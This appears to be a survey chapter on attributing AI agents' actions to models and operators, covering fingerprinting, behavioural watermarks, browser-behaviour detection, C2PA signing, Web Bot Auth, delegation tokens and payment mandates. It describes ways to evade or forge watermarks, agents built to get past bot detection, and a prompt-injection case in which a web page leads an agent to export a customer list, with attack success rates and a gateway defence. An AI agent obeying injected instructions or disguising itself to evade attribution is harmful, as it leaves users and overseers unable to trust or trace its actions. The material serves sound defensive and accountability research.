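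CAPTA lets a website ask a visiting agent such questions in place of the usual CAPTCHA. With ten questions, it identified the right model among 25 with 99.0 percent accuracy. With 30 answers, it was 99.7 percent accurate across 28 combinations of agent software and model. The method is unusually convenient for a victim because it doesn't require knowing where the agent is running. Attackers could use it too, and Yan and colleagues present it as something a malicious website might do before choosing an attack that suits the model.

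The method requires the website to record each candidate's typical behavior in advance. It also depends on the operator not interfering with the model's answers, and the reported accuracy doesn't cover cases where the operator does.

If a model is not on the list, the tester may still be able to find its ancestor. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) traces models much as scholars trace manuscripts, through copied mistakes. It selects multiple-choice questions to which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that unrelated models seldom give. A descendant tends to repeat those answers. In one illustration with 40 selected questions, a descendant agreed with the original on 39 and an unrelated model agreed on 10. With random questions, the figures were 32 and 21.

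Across 770 pairs of models, Stemma detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs at a false positive rate of 1 percent. The tester needs the original model's internal probabilities to choose the questions, but needs only ordinary text answers from the suspect model. The result assumes that the suspect model's provider does nothing to evade the test, and Nasery and colleagues give good reason to doubt this.

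*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether a suspect model's outputs agree with the original's more than unrelated models' outputs usually do. *Witness Overlap* (2026) retested this method, which identified 146 of 160 related pairs and falsely matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The method can still miss a descendant that behaves differently after extensive modification, or falsely match similar models that were developed independently.

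If a developer searching for copies checked 200,000 unrelated models, Stemma's 1 percent false-positive rate would produce about 2,000 false matches. A rate of one in 2,400 would produce about 83, but that rate is based on a single error and is very uncertain.

### Comparing the weights

The most reliable tests compare the weights of two models directly. The tests in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) rely on the arbitrary order of the thousands of units in each layer. Random numbers at the start of training influence what each unit ends up doing. Fine-tuning then adjusts the units but usually leaves their order unchanged.

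The test finds the closest match in the second model for each unit in the first. If the models are related, each unit tends to match the one in the same position, but if they were trained independently, the matches come in random order. With ten units, the chance of all ten lining up by accident would be one in 3.6 million. The actual test allows for imperfect matches and calculates the exact probability that unrelated models would agree so well.

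Among 210 pairs of models, the test correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One descendant had received 750 billion tokens of further training, more than a third of the amount used to train the original. Evidence of a model's origin therefore survives far more training than a watermark in its weights does.

Someone who disguises the weights can defeat this first test. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second one, which also works on models with different architectures. It gave a clear signal for every related pair of models they tried, including pairs in which they had retrained whole layers from scratch. Its results on 141 unrelated pairs looked like those of a calibrated test, but it has no proven error rate.

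Other weight comparisons have become more sensitive or more specific. *SELF* (2025) recognised all six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B in its test, including some that earlier methods had missed. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) used more than 110 pairs to distinguish unrelated models from models in the same series and models with a shared base. Weights can also help show which of two models came first. The output comparison in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, however, shows only that two models are related, according to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026).

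All these tests need the suspect's weights. A tester has them if the suspect has published the model, and an investigator might get them by seizing a computer, but a victim who sees only an agent's messages cannot run the tests. The test by Zhu and colleagues also treats a model trained from scratch on another model's outputs as independent, so it can detect reused weights but not imitated behaviour.

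### From the model to its user

Two cases from 2024 show what these methods can establish. The makers of Llama3-V presented it without proper credit, but it turned out to be a derivative of another model. Nasery and colleagues report that public scrutiny using fingerprints led to its withdrawal. In the other case, an anonymous Hugging Face user posted miqu-1-70b, an internal model that Mistral had shared privately with early users. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights that it descended from Llama 2 70B, but their comparison could not reveal who had posted it.

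A different mark in each early user's copy might have narrowed the search. *The Stable Signature* similarly suggests giving each group of an image generator's users a unique watermark. Such marks could help trace a private leak if they survived, but they don't help once a developer offers the same file to the public. A fingerprint then identifies a model that thousands of people may have downloaded, and the weights don't record which of them ran it.

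If only one company hosts the model, identifying it can still narrow the search to that company's logs. If the model is open-weight, investigators can check with the companies that host it, but the operator may not have used any of them.

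## Marks and patterns in an agent's actions

Sometimes an investigator has only a record of what an agent did, such as the pages it opened, the items it bought or the commands it ran, with no text to test and no access to the model. Researchers have tried to hide watermarks in an agent's choice of actions. Websites also try to recognise agents by patterns of behaviour that nobody added deliberately.

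### How much a choice can carry

A text watermark largely disappears when software turns a model's words into actions. If a model writes that it will bookmark a travel post, the website receives only the bookmark, not the word choices that carried the watermark. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 24 of 29 commercial agent platforms showed outsiders the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On those platforms, outsiders can check a watermark only if it is in the actions.

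Actions have much less room for a mark than prose does. A choice between two equally likely options can carry at most one bit, the information in a coin flip. Ten such choices carry at most 10 bits, enough to tell 2¹⁰ = 1,024 agents apart. But usually one option is more sensible than the other. If an agent takes it with probability p, the most that one choice can carry is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

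When p is 95 percent, H is about 0.29 bits, so the same 10 bits need about 35 choices. When only one option makes sense, the choice carries no information.

Ten bits are also too few to support an accusation, because an unmarked record could decode to one of the 1,024 names by chance. The mark needs spare bits as a check. In tests of the AgentMark scheme, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that each spare bit roughly halved the chance that an unmarked record would pass. Ten spare bits would reduce that chance to about one in 1,000, but the mark would then need 20 bits, or about 70 of the lopsided choices.

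How long that takes depends on the work. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, AgentMark could hide 25 to 28 bits per task. In ToolBench, which tests the use of online software tools, it could hide about five, or about two with a different model that finished in fewer steps. In *TRACE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) counted only about 1.4 decisions per ToolBench task in which the agent had a real alternative. A single purchase will therefore seldom involve enough free choices to hold an identifier, though an agent that works for 59 hours, as MJ Rathbun did, might make enough.

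### Hiding a mark in the choices

The simplest way to mark an agent's actions is to make some more likely than others. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated social-media users who could like, bookmark, share, comment, browse or download. In each round, the model assigned a probability to each action. Software then used a secret key and the round number to pick three of the six actions, multiplied their probabilities by at least 1.5, and drew the next action using the adjusted values.

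Over 50 rounds, chance would produce about 25 actions from the favoured sets. The marked agents took about 40, which gives z-scores between 4.0 and 4.8. A threshold of 2 separated all 12 marked runs from all 12 unmarked runs, but 12 unmarked runs are far too few to establish a low false positive rate.

Bias can also make an agent worse at its task, because small distortions add up over many steps. AgentMark reports that a biased watermark lowered the success rate on one set of ALFWorld tasks from 89.5 to 78.8 percent, but only from 96.8 to 94.5 percent on a second set.

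AgentMark avoids the bias by hiding the identifier in randomness that the agent would have used anyway. Suppose the model gives option A a probability of 70 percent and option B 30 percent. The software splits the draw into two cases:

- In 40 percent of draws, it takes A and hides nothing.
- In the other 60 percent, A and B are equally likely, and the next bit of the identifier, scrambled with the key, decides between them.

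A still comes up 40 + 30 = 70 percent of the time, and each choice hides 0.6 bits on average. If the probabilities are 95 and 5 percent, the method hides only 0.1 bits per choice, about a third of the theoretical limit. Hiding 10 bits would then take about 100 choices, compared with 35 in theory.

To read the mark, a checker needs the key and, for every step, the action, the probabilities behind it and the agent's context at the time. A shop that receives an order sees only the action. Whoever runs the agent has the full record, so the mark is more useful for auditing a cooperative company's logs than for helping a victim.

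Later schemes need less information or tolerate gaps better. Agent Guide relies on the number of each round, so one missing step misaligns everything after it. SeqWM, the scheme by An and colleagues, uses the three preceding actions, so a missing step spoils at most four of the checks on each hidden signal. The checker needs the actions and the options available at each step, but not their probabilities.

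*TrajMark* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks coding agents. When an agent is about to read a file, software sometimes replaces its command with a similar one that reads the same file. The key and the file's name determine which command the software uses. Pooling many runs reveals a six-bit identifier, which is enough to distinguish 64 deployments.

*Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentAnchor, a watermark that slightly biases an agent's choices. AgentAnchor mixes a new session number into the key for every run. Checking for the watermark requires the logged probabilities.

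| Scheme | Tests | Detection | Task success without and with the mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentMark | Household chores, online tools | Identifiers decoded correctly in a tool-use test | 89.5% and 89.3% (first set of chores); 59.9% and 59.7% (tools) |
| SeqWM | Household chores, online tools, simulated Reddit | Mark found in all nine combinations of test and model, at a 1% threshold | Main results cover detection only |
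| TrajMark | Software repair, with three agent programs | Right identifier in all 27 batches of 50 runs | 26.3% and 26.9% |
| AgentAnchor | Household chores, online shopping | Right owner in 42 of 50 and 13 of 30 single runs, and in every group of five runs | No claim of equal performance |

These results come from the schemes' own designers. When An and colleagues retested Agent Guide, it missed the 1 percent threshold in all nine combinations. They were testing a rival method on small models, but the gap from the original results is large enough to justify caution about the other schemes.

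SeqWM and AgentAnchor test a score by recalculating it with about 1,000 or more random keys. If the true key gives a higher score than nearly all of them, the record is probably marked. This guarantee holds only on average over possible keys, like the text-watermark guarantees that Dao and colleagues criticised. Agents of different owners often repeat the same routines, such as searching, opening a result and reading it. If a common routine happens to match an owner's key, many unmarked records could match too. AgentAnchor's session numbers should reduce this risk, because they change the favoured actions with every run.

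### When someone else holds the records

AgentAnchor's session numbers mainly defend against forgery. Gateways and tool servers that handle an agent's traffic can see many marked runs, and may learn from them which actions an owner's key favours. Using their own versions of the earlier schemes, Rahaman and colleagues simulated an observer with 200 marked records who altered 50 unmarked ones to imitate the owner.

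| How the key varied | Forgeries that passed a check for the owner's mark | Forgeries that the checker attributed to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| As in AgentMark | 17 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| As in SeqWM | 9 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| AgentAnchor without session numbers | 41 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
| AgentAnchor with new session numbers | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The protection depends on someone trustworthy issuing the session numbers. When the observer had already seen records from the same sessions, the checker attributed 25 of 50 forgeries to the owner.

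Whoever stores an agent's logs can also damage the marks in them. Gao and colleagues consider a company that resells another developer's agent under its own name and stores all the logs. Their scheme, TRACE, puts one mark in the agent's choice of actions and another in the number of records that follow each choice. The mark in the actions was still detectable after 70 percent of steps were removed, and rewording the log cannot affect the mark in the record counts. A reseller who both deletes and rewords can mostly defeat the two marks, but Gao and colleagues argue that this would ruin the service it sells. That argument is reasonable for a reseller with customers to keep, but much weaker for a suspect who hands over logs after an incident.

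Other schemes also withstand accidental damage better than deliberate editing. TrajMark recovered the right identifier at least 96 percent of the time after random damage to 20 percent of actions. When an attacker knew which actions carried the mark and deleted 30 percent of them, TrajMark succeeded in only 10 of 27 batches. AgentMark recovered the right bits from 17 percent of marked steps after a model reworded what the agent had seen without changing the facts. AgentAnchor identified no owners, even from groups of five household runs, after edits to the fields its check relies on most.

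### Recognising agents by how they browse

Websites can notice a visitor's odd behavior without a planted mark. *A Whole New World* (2025) notes that agents resemble one another much more than human visitors do. Some run as browser extensions that a page can detect, and some fill in forms instantly or move the mouse unnaturally.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) measured these differences on a website they built. Seven browsing agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and the open-source Browser Use, booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made about 1,000 visits, and 56 students supplied 546 more for comparison. The site recorded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen resolution, and 50 features of typing, scrolling and mouse movement. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the visits and tested it on the rest.

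Browser features were of limited use because several agents shared the same browser. Behaviour distinguished the agents much better, both from people and from each other. Some pasted text where a person would type, some repeatedly deleted and retyped text, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. The classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial bot detection caught only one. However, the classifier had an advantage because it had trained on those agents on the same site.

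*Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) combines a visitor's behaviour on the page with the timing of its requests, the way its software sets up an encrypted connection, and the technical headers it sends. The paper's test pages are designed to show how an agent perceives a site. On one, a button appears only when the pointer is over a panel. A person has to find it with the mouse, but an agent that reads the page's code may press it without going near the panel. Other pages test whether an agent waits for feedback, and whether it chooses answers by their visible text or by hidden labels.

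### An operator who changes the software

Most of these browsing habits come from the software around the model. The model may choose which button to click, but the software determines how the pointer gets there. An operator can therefore change the pattern by switching software, without changing the model. Yan, Huang and Duan test the model more directly by asking visiting agents questions, although an operator can interfere with the answers.

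Wang and colleagues tested how well a site can recognise seven products as their makers supplied them, so their results do not measure how well it would recognise an agent whose operator had tried to disguise it. They expect that future agents may behave more like people, and they describe bot detection as an arms race in which operators of older kinds of bot already imitate human visitors. Even an ordinary update to an agent could make a classifier out of date.

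Dishonest operators who run their own software can leave out a behavioural watermark, because in the published schemes the software that selects the agent's actions also adds the mark. Zeng and colleagues explicitly exclude the case where a dishonest party runs the agent. TRACE assumes that the developer controls how the agent makes its choices, and AgentAnchor assumes that the agent's owner keeps the key secret and adds the mark honestly. Their tests cover tampering with records afterwards, which is an easier problem.

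The marks are therefore best suited to agents that a company runs entirely on its own computers, because a customer can give such an agent instructions but can't replace the part that chooses its actions. MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent's software themselves, so none of these schemes would have constrained them.

### From a kind of agent to its operator

A website that recognises a visitor as ChatGPT Agent has identified a product with many users. That can be enough if the website wants to block agents, charge them or slow them down. But two customers who use the same agent for the same task may leave nearly identical patterns, and even a distinctive pattern would not by itself identify the customer.

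Browser features can sometimes link several visits to one computer. They work less well when an agent runs in the cloud, where many customers may share the same set-up. When an agent runs in its user's own browser, the features may describe the user's computer, but the site still has to find out whose computer it is.

A behavioural watermark can carry an identifier for one deployment, but someone has to keep a reliable list of which customer received which identifier. In TrajMark, anyone who holds the key can produce a valid mark for any identifier on the list. A company that checks its own marks could therefore frame a customer, and an outsider could not tell from the mark alone.

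### People mistaken for agents

Some of the behaviors used to identify agents are also common among people. Password managers fill in forms instantly, many people paste text they wrote elsewhere, and someone who navigates by keyboard may never move the pointer. If a classifier was trained on students using a mouse, the actions of people who use screen readers or voice control may be especially unlike its training data.

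The study by Wang and colleagues is too small to show how often this would happen. Holding back 20 percent of the 546 human visits leaves about 109 for testing. Even if the classifier got every one right, its true error rate on similar visitors could be almost 3 percent. The uncertainty is even greater because each student made several visits and all the students attended one university.

Most visitors to many sites are people, so even an accurate classifier can flag as many people as agents. Suppose 1 percent of a site's visits come from browsing agents, and a classifier catches 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of people. Out of 100,000 visits, it would flag 990 agents and 990 people. A flagged visitor would be equally likely to be a person or an agent, so the flag alone would not be enough to attribute a visit to an agent. A site could still reasonably respond to a flag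 with an extra check, provided that people with disabilities can pass it.

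## Signatures on content and on agents' requests

A company can put a digital signature on each request its agents send, so that websites can recognise the agents without having to infer what they are from their mouse movements. It can sign the pictures its models produce in much the same way. These signatures are far harder to fake than typing habits, but they depend on the company choosing to sign.

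### A picture's record, from creation to checking

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the main standard for signed content. The standard defines a signed record, called a manifest, that accompanies a file and describes the file's origin and edit history. Adobe Photoshop and some Nikon, Leica and Sony cameras support these records (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026, *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*).

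For an AI-generated picture, the process has four main steps:

1. The generator's software lists statements about the picture, for example that an AI model created it and which program was used.
2. The software computes a hash of the file, a short value that changes if anything in the file changes, and adds it to the record.
3. The software signs the record with a secret key and attaches a certificate that links the matching public key to its owner. A separate service can add a trusted time.
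4. Whoever receives the picture uses software that recomputes the hash, checks the signature and checks that the certificate comes from an issuer they trust.

If a forger changes the picture or the record, one of these checks fails. To make a new record in the company's name, the forger needs the company's secret key or a way to make the company's equipment sign it.

The same strictness makes records easy to lose, since even resizing or compressing a picture invalidates its record. Anyone can also delete the record.

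Even a valid record doesn't show that its statements are true, only which key signed them.

A signing device can fail even if nobody steals its key. Nikon learned this in September 2025, when a photographer showed that its Z6III camera could put a valid signature on a picture taken by a different camera. Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates it had issued, which tells checking software to stop trusting them. The revocation also cast doubt on genuine photographs signed with those certificates.

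### When the record contradicts the watermark

A picture can have both a C2PA record and an invisible watermark. Different software checks each of them, and neither check takes account of the other. Nemecek and colleagues set out the possible combinations:

| C2PA record | AI watermark | What a checker can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or invalid | Not found | Nothing about the picture's origin |
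| Missing or invalid | Found | AI probably made it, but its history is unknown |
| Valid | Not found | The record is the only evidence |
| Valid, and mentions AI | Found | The two agree |
| Valid, but doesn't mention AI | Found | The two contradict each other |

To show that the last combination can occur, they generated 500 pictures with the model Stable Diffusion XL and gave each one a 256-bit watermark. They then signed the pictures with records that described an edit in a photo program and did not mention AI. The pictures passed both checks. They did not need to steal a key or break any cryptography, because the C2PA standard does not require signers to disclose that AI made a picture.

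The researchers counted a watermark as found if at least 192 of its 256 bits (75 percent) were correct. If the bits read from an unmarked picture were fair coin flips, an average of 128 would match, with a standard deviation of 8. The threshold is therefore eight standard deviations above chance, much stricter than the thresholds common for text.

They propose checking the record and the watermark together and flagging any contradictions. They tested this on 500 pictures for each of four combinations of the two, and on three more sets of 500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The joint check classified all 3,500 pictures correctly.

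That result applies to pictures that still have their watermark. None of the three changes was meant to remove it. A forger could probably do so by having another model redraw the picture, which would leave the misleading record as the only evidence. A contradiction between the record and the watermark also doesn't show which is wrong. The signer may have lied or edited a picture without knowing that AI had made it, or someone may have copied a watermark onto a real photograph.

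Many AI-generated pictures will have neither a watermark nor a C2PA-style label. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey in which only 38 percent of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used C2PA-style labels.

### Finding a lost record

The C2PA standard includes a way to recover a picture's record if it is lost. A service can keep a copy of each record in a registry and use the picture to find it. The picture may contain a watermark that holds the record's lookup key. Otherwise, software can compute a fingerprint of the picture, a short summary that stays similar when the picture changes slightly, and look for a close match in the registry.

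Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni compared 12 watermarking methods and 35 fingerprinting methods for images, audio and video in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026). Their largest registry held 98,985 images. For the main image results, they set the fingerprint thresholds so that unrelated images would match about once in ten million comparisons.

Each search compares a picture with everything in the registry, so false matches become more common as the registry grows. About one search in 100 would still produce a false match in a registry of 100,000 pictures, and about one in ten in a registry of a million. A false match attaches somebody else's history to the picture.

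At this threshold, the best fingerprinting methods recognised 75.5 percent of altered images, but their developers had trained them on data restricted to non-commercial use. The best method that a business could freely use recognised 65.0 percent.

The detectors for TrustMark, a family of watermarks, reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 percent of unmarked images. Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore recommend testing for the specific message the checker expects. That works for a publisher checking its own pictures, but not for a victim who has a picture of unknown origin and doesn't know which message to expect.

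Watermarks and fingerprints often fail on different pictures, so using both helps. When the researchers tried both on the same attacked copies, at least one of them worked for 69 percent of the images. However, adding a watermark changed 62.0 percent of images so much that ISCC, an open standard for fingerprints, no longer matched them to the originals. A service that uses both should probably compute the fingerprint after it adds the watermark.

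Even a correct watermark or fingerprint match can mislead. If someone alters one face in a signed news photograph, the rest of the picture may be similar enough to retrieve the original record. The hash will not match, but harmless compression also changes the hash, so a person has to compare the picture with the original to tell whether the content was changed. The C2PA standard therefore forbids services from treating either kind of match as a substitute for the hash.

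### How an agent signs a web request

C2PA records can help attribute pictures an agent publishes, but most of an agent's online actions are requests to websites. Websites have traditionally identified automated visitors by a line of text the software sends to identify itself, or by the visitor's internet address. Anyone can copy the text, and an address may not show which company sent the request because many companies rent computers from the same cloud provider.

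Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with a signature. The current draft, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, comes from engineers at Cloudflare, which protects websites and delivers their pages, and Google. If a company at agent.example runs a shopping agent that visits shop.example, the process is as follows:

1. The company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed address on agent.example.
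2. Before each request, the agent's software signs a short list of details with the secret key. The list includes the name shop.example, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and the address of the directory.
3. The software sends the signature and these details along with the request.
4. The shop's software fetches the directory, or uses a saved copy, and finds the right key. It then checks the signature and the expiry time.
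5. The shop decides what to do with the request. On Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*, a page about one company's version of the system, the options for a verified bot are to allow, challenge, delay or block it.

A shop that verifies the signature on an agent's request learns that someone with a key published at a particular domain, such as agent.example, signed it. According to Meunier and Major, the signature does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They also advise against giving individuals their own keys, to protect privacy. A valid signature from ChatGPT Agent therefore identifies OpenAI, and only OpenAI's records could identify the customer.

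The draft is intended for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". An operator who gets a bad reputation under one address can start again under another.

### What the signature covers

A signature protects only the parts of a request that it covers. Encryption keeps most outsiders from seeing a request, but the website can copy the signature, and so can any company that handles the site's traffic. What they can do with the copy depends on how much of the request the agent signed.

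| What the agent signed | What the copied signature would fit until it expires |
|---|---|
| The site's name, the minimum for a request | Any request to that site, with any content |
| The site's name, the type of request and the full address | The same type of request to the same address, with any content |
| All of these and a hash of the content | Only a repeat of the same request |

The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours. A site can also ask for a single-use number, but it then has to keep a record of used numbers.

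These choices matter if a signature later becomes evidence. Suppose an agent posts a defamatory comment and signs only the site's name. The site can show that the company's key signed a request to it that day, but not that the request contained those words. A dishonest site could attach the signature to a comment it wrote itself. Signing a hash of the content would prevent this. Meunier and Major leave the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to protect.

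A site can also attribute a request to the wrong company if it checks the signature carelessly. It has to confirm that the key belongs to the address named in the request. If it only checks that it has seen the key before, a sender could sign with their own key and name another company's address. That company would have no way to notice or stop this.

### Credentials that name the user and the permission

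Web Bot Auth does not show whether a customer authorised the agent's request. Permissions usually depend on OAuth. Flanagan (2026) explains in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that OAuth lets someone give an application access to their calendar, for example, without handing over a password. The application receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request.

If an agent uses its owner's token, the service's records show only the owner. Darinor (2026), in *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*, describes an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because a web page contained instructions to do so. The log shows an employee running an export they were allowed to run. A standard from 2020 avoids this with a token that identifies both the person who delegated the task and the agent acting for them. Darinor, a small company that writes about security, says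 most agent software doesn't use the standard.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a demonstration, built on Amazon's cloud service, for organisations whose engineers run agents on their own laptops. Temporary credentials show whether a person or an agent is acting, which agent it is and which session it belongs to, and the service records this in its log. An administrator who found that some data had disappeared could trace the deletion to a session and an employee, which the watermarks in commercial use do not allow.

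The demonstration works because agents such as Claude Code and Codex openly give a session number to the programs they launch. Steele notes that agents generally don't try to hide. If someone removed the session numbers, the agent's actions would probably look in the log like an engineer's manual work.

Delegation is harder to record when it crosses company boundaries. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main technical standards body, recommends that each step in a chain only be able to narrow the authority it received. If a user allows an agent to spend $200 on a flight, the agent could pass on permission to spend $150 but not $300. With existing tokens, the company at the end of the chain often has to trust the issuer to enforce this, because it can't check the whole chain. That trust is harder to justify when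 the two companies have no earlier agreement.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), addresses how to find out who made a mistake when agents delegate tasks to one another. In its example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they can't cancel. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, each agent and each outside service keep separate records that share an identifier for the task. An auditor could then compare what the user requested with what each agent passed on.

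Kühlewind and Birkholz want records stored separately from the agent. An operator can use a log kept by the agent itself to find faults, but outsiders can't treat that log as proof because the operator could have changed it.

### Identifying one agent among many copies

A token may identify a type of software without identifying the particular copy that acted. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors propose giving each instance of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. Chan and his co-authors think identifiers are most justified for systems that make financial transactions or contact people.

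Such an identifier would be close to ideal for attribution because it would link an action directly to a session. But it relies on whoever deploys the agent to attach it and keep its information accurate. Standards groups have also not settled what should be identified. Flanagan (*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, 2026) reports that participants at an IETF meeting in November 2026 were still discussing the difference between identifying software and identifying one running copy of it.

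Flanagan also points out that a service can check whether an agent has permission without learning who gave it. That would protect, for example, someone whose agent is looking for a new job. An investigator would then need a way to recover the person's name after an incident.

### Payments

Payment companies have a reason to record permissions, since someone has to bear the loss when a customer disputes a purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records the customer's instructions in signed "mandates". Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signatures based on Web Bot Auth to help merchants recognise approved agents. Mastercard released Verifiable Intent in March 2026. *The Three Levels*, a post on a developers' forum, describes it as creating a tamper-resistant record.

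With such records, a merchant could show that a customer had authorised a purchase, and a customer could show that an agent had exceeded its limit. They are better evidence of responsibility than a watermark or a signed web request. Loosemore (2026), who wrote the briefing *Know Your Agent* for public services and businesses, thinks early payment schemes show how a signed instruction, a restricted means of payment and a proper record might fit together, but does not know whether this approach will extend to benefits, health or housing.

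The records exist only if the agent uses one of these schemes. An agent that types a customer's ordinary card number into a checkout page may look like the customer.

### Standards in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is further along than most of this work. The IETF approved it as a working-group document on 1 September 2026. It is still a draft, as specification.website's *Web Bot Auth* stresses, but Cloudflare already checks its signatures and a growing number of major crawlers send them.

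Delegation is less settled. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) discusses three main proposals, two of which were developed independently but are both called AAuth. One AAuth is now contributing to work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, and the other would extend OAuth. The third proposal comes from an IETF group that works on identities for software. The IETF's OAuth group also held a series of meetings in September to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still suit agents.

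The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for signing in without passwords, is working on how agents prove their identity and act for users. According to AgentLair (2026), a company blog, the group is drawing on AP2 and Verifiable Intent and has co-chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

Traceability across a whole chain of agents is at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson asked the IETF for a session on a project called AUDIT, aiming to form a working group. The project would define common formats for audit records and a way to pass the shared identifiers between services. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, according to the history of Kühlewind (2026), *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*.

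AUDIT got a session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions and gave the most time, 30 minutes, to open discussion of the project's scope and charter. Participants were therefore still discussing what a working group should do, and a finished standard is probably a long way off.

In February 2026 the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software agents. It asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing standards to these agents.

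### How many agents sign

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agent products and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Six others used browser-like identification and home or local internet addresses, which made them look like human visitors. For 21 of the 30, the index found no documentation that they disclosed by default that they were AI.

Those figures describe products rather than traffic, and more companies have since begun signing requests. But Meunier and Major write that most web requests carry no signature.

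Cloudflare reported in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than half of internet traffic in 2026 was not human, though this includes search engines and programs that collect training data. The security company HUMAN Security found that traffic from agents that take actions, such as filling in forms, grew 7,851 percent in a year (Fortune, 2026). That is roughly an 80-fold increase from an unstated starting point. Neither figure measures the share of agents' requests that had a signature, so the count of products is a better guide to adoption than the growth in traffic.

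### When a request has no signature

Unless a site requires signatures, the lack of one on a request reveals nothing about the sender. The request could come from a person, an honest company that hasn't adopted the system, or an operator who is hiding.

Requiring signatures is practical on a channel built only for agents, and Loosemore recommends the rule "No signature, no entry" there. Each agent has to identify a company that can answer for it, and the site can suspend that company's access after an incident.

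On an ordinary web page, refusing every unsigned request would shut out people, because their browsers don't normally sign requests this way. The site would have to refuse only unsigned agents. It would have to recognise them by their behaviour, which is error-prone. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* notes that BrowserUse markets its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

When an agent works in its user's own browser, the site may receive the same cookies, account name and device information as it would from the user, even if the agent does nothing to disguise itself. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a logged-in session as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human performed the actions.

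Signatures are therefore most useful for attributing the actions of operators who don't hide. The company whose price-monitoring agent overwhelms another firm's servers would be easy to contact if the agent signed its requests. MJ Rathbun's operator, who wanted to stay anonymous, would have had no reason to sign anything that led back to them.

### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals a company's secret key can sign requests that are indistinguishable from the company's own. Pay-TV operators had the same problem when keys leaked, but they could broadcast replacements to every subscriber.

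Web Bot Auth has no way to tell websites immediately that a key is no longer safe. The company that published the key can remove it from its directory, but a site will continue to accept the key until it refreshes its saved copy of the directory. In the draft's example, a site may keep that copy for a day, so if it saved the directory just before the company removed a stolen key, the thief could keep signing requests that the site accepts for almost a full day.

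Shorter storage times would reduce this period but make sites fetch the directory more often. Meunier and Major also tell sites not to discard saved keys just because the directory is unavailable, since one company's technical failure would otherwise make all its agents unverifiable. A chip that never releases the key can make theft harder, but someone who controls the computer could still use the chip to sign.

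A valid signature is therefore strong evidence that the company's key was used, but weaker evidence that the company itself acted, because someone may have stolen the key. The company's denial is much more plausible if it reported the theft at the time than if it first mentions a theft after being accused.

### Hijacked agents

An attacker who can change what the agent does doesn't need to steal a key. If a malicious instruction in a web page or an email leads the agent to send money or disclose data, the agent's software will sign the resulting requests as usual, even though neither the company nor the user chose the action.

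How often such attacks succeed depends heavily on the model. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested 15 models on eight attacks based on incidents that Shapira and colleagues recorded. Some models refused every attack, while the worst fully tested one refused 38 percent. Even the most expensive model refused only half.

Kodathala then put a gateway, a checking program on a separate computer, between the agents and their tools. For each action, the gateway finds the user's latest verified message and checks whether that user may take the action. It can restrict files, web addresses and recipients, and limit how often an agent uses a tool. The agent can't read or change the rules.

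With the gateway in place, none of the attacks succeeded on any of the 15 models. On a separate set of simulated banking tasks, the gateway blocked all seven harmful actions the agents attempted. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. A competing defence, which labels untrusted text for the model, let two attacks succeed.

Kodathala also compared designs on nine of the recorded incidents:

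| Design | Incidents blocked |
|---|---|
| Delegation tokens without rules for individual actions | 0 of 9 |
| Rules for individual actions without checking who sent each message | 4 of 9 |
| The gateway, which does both | 9 of 9 |

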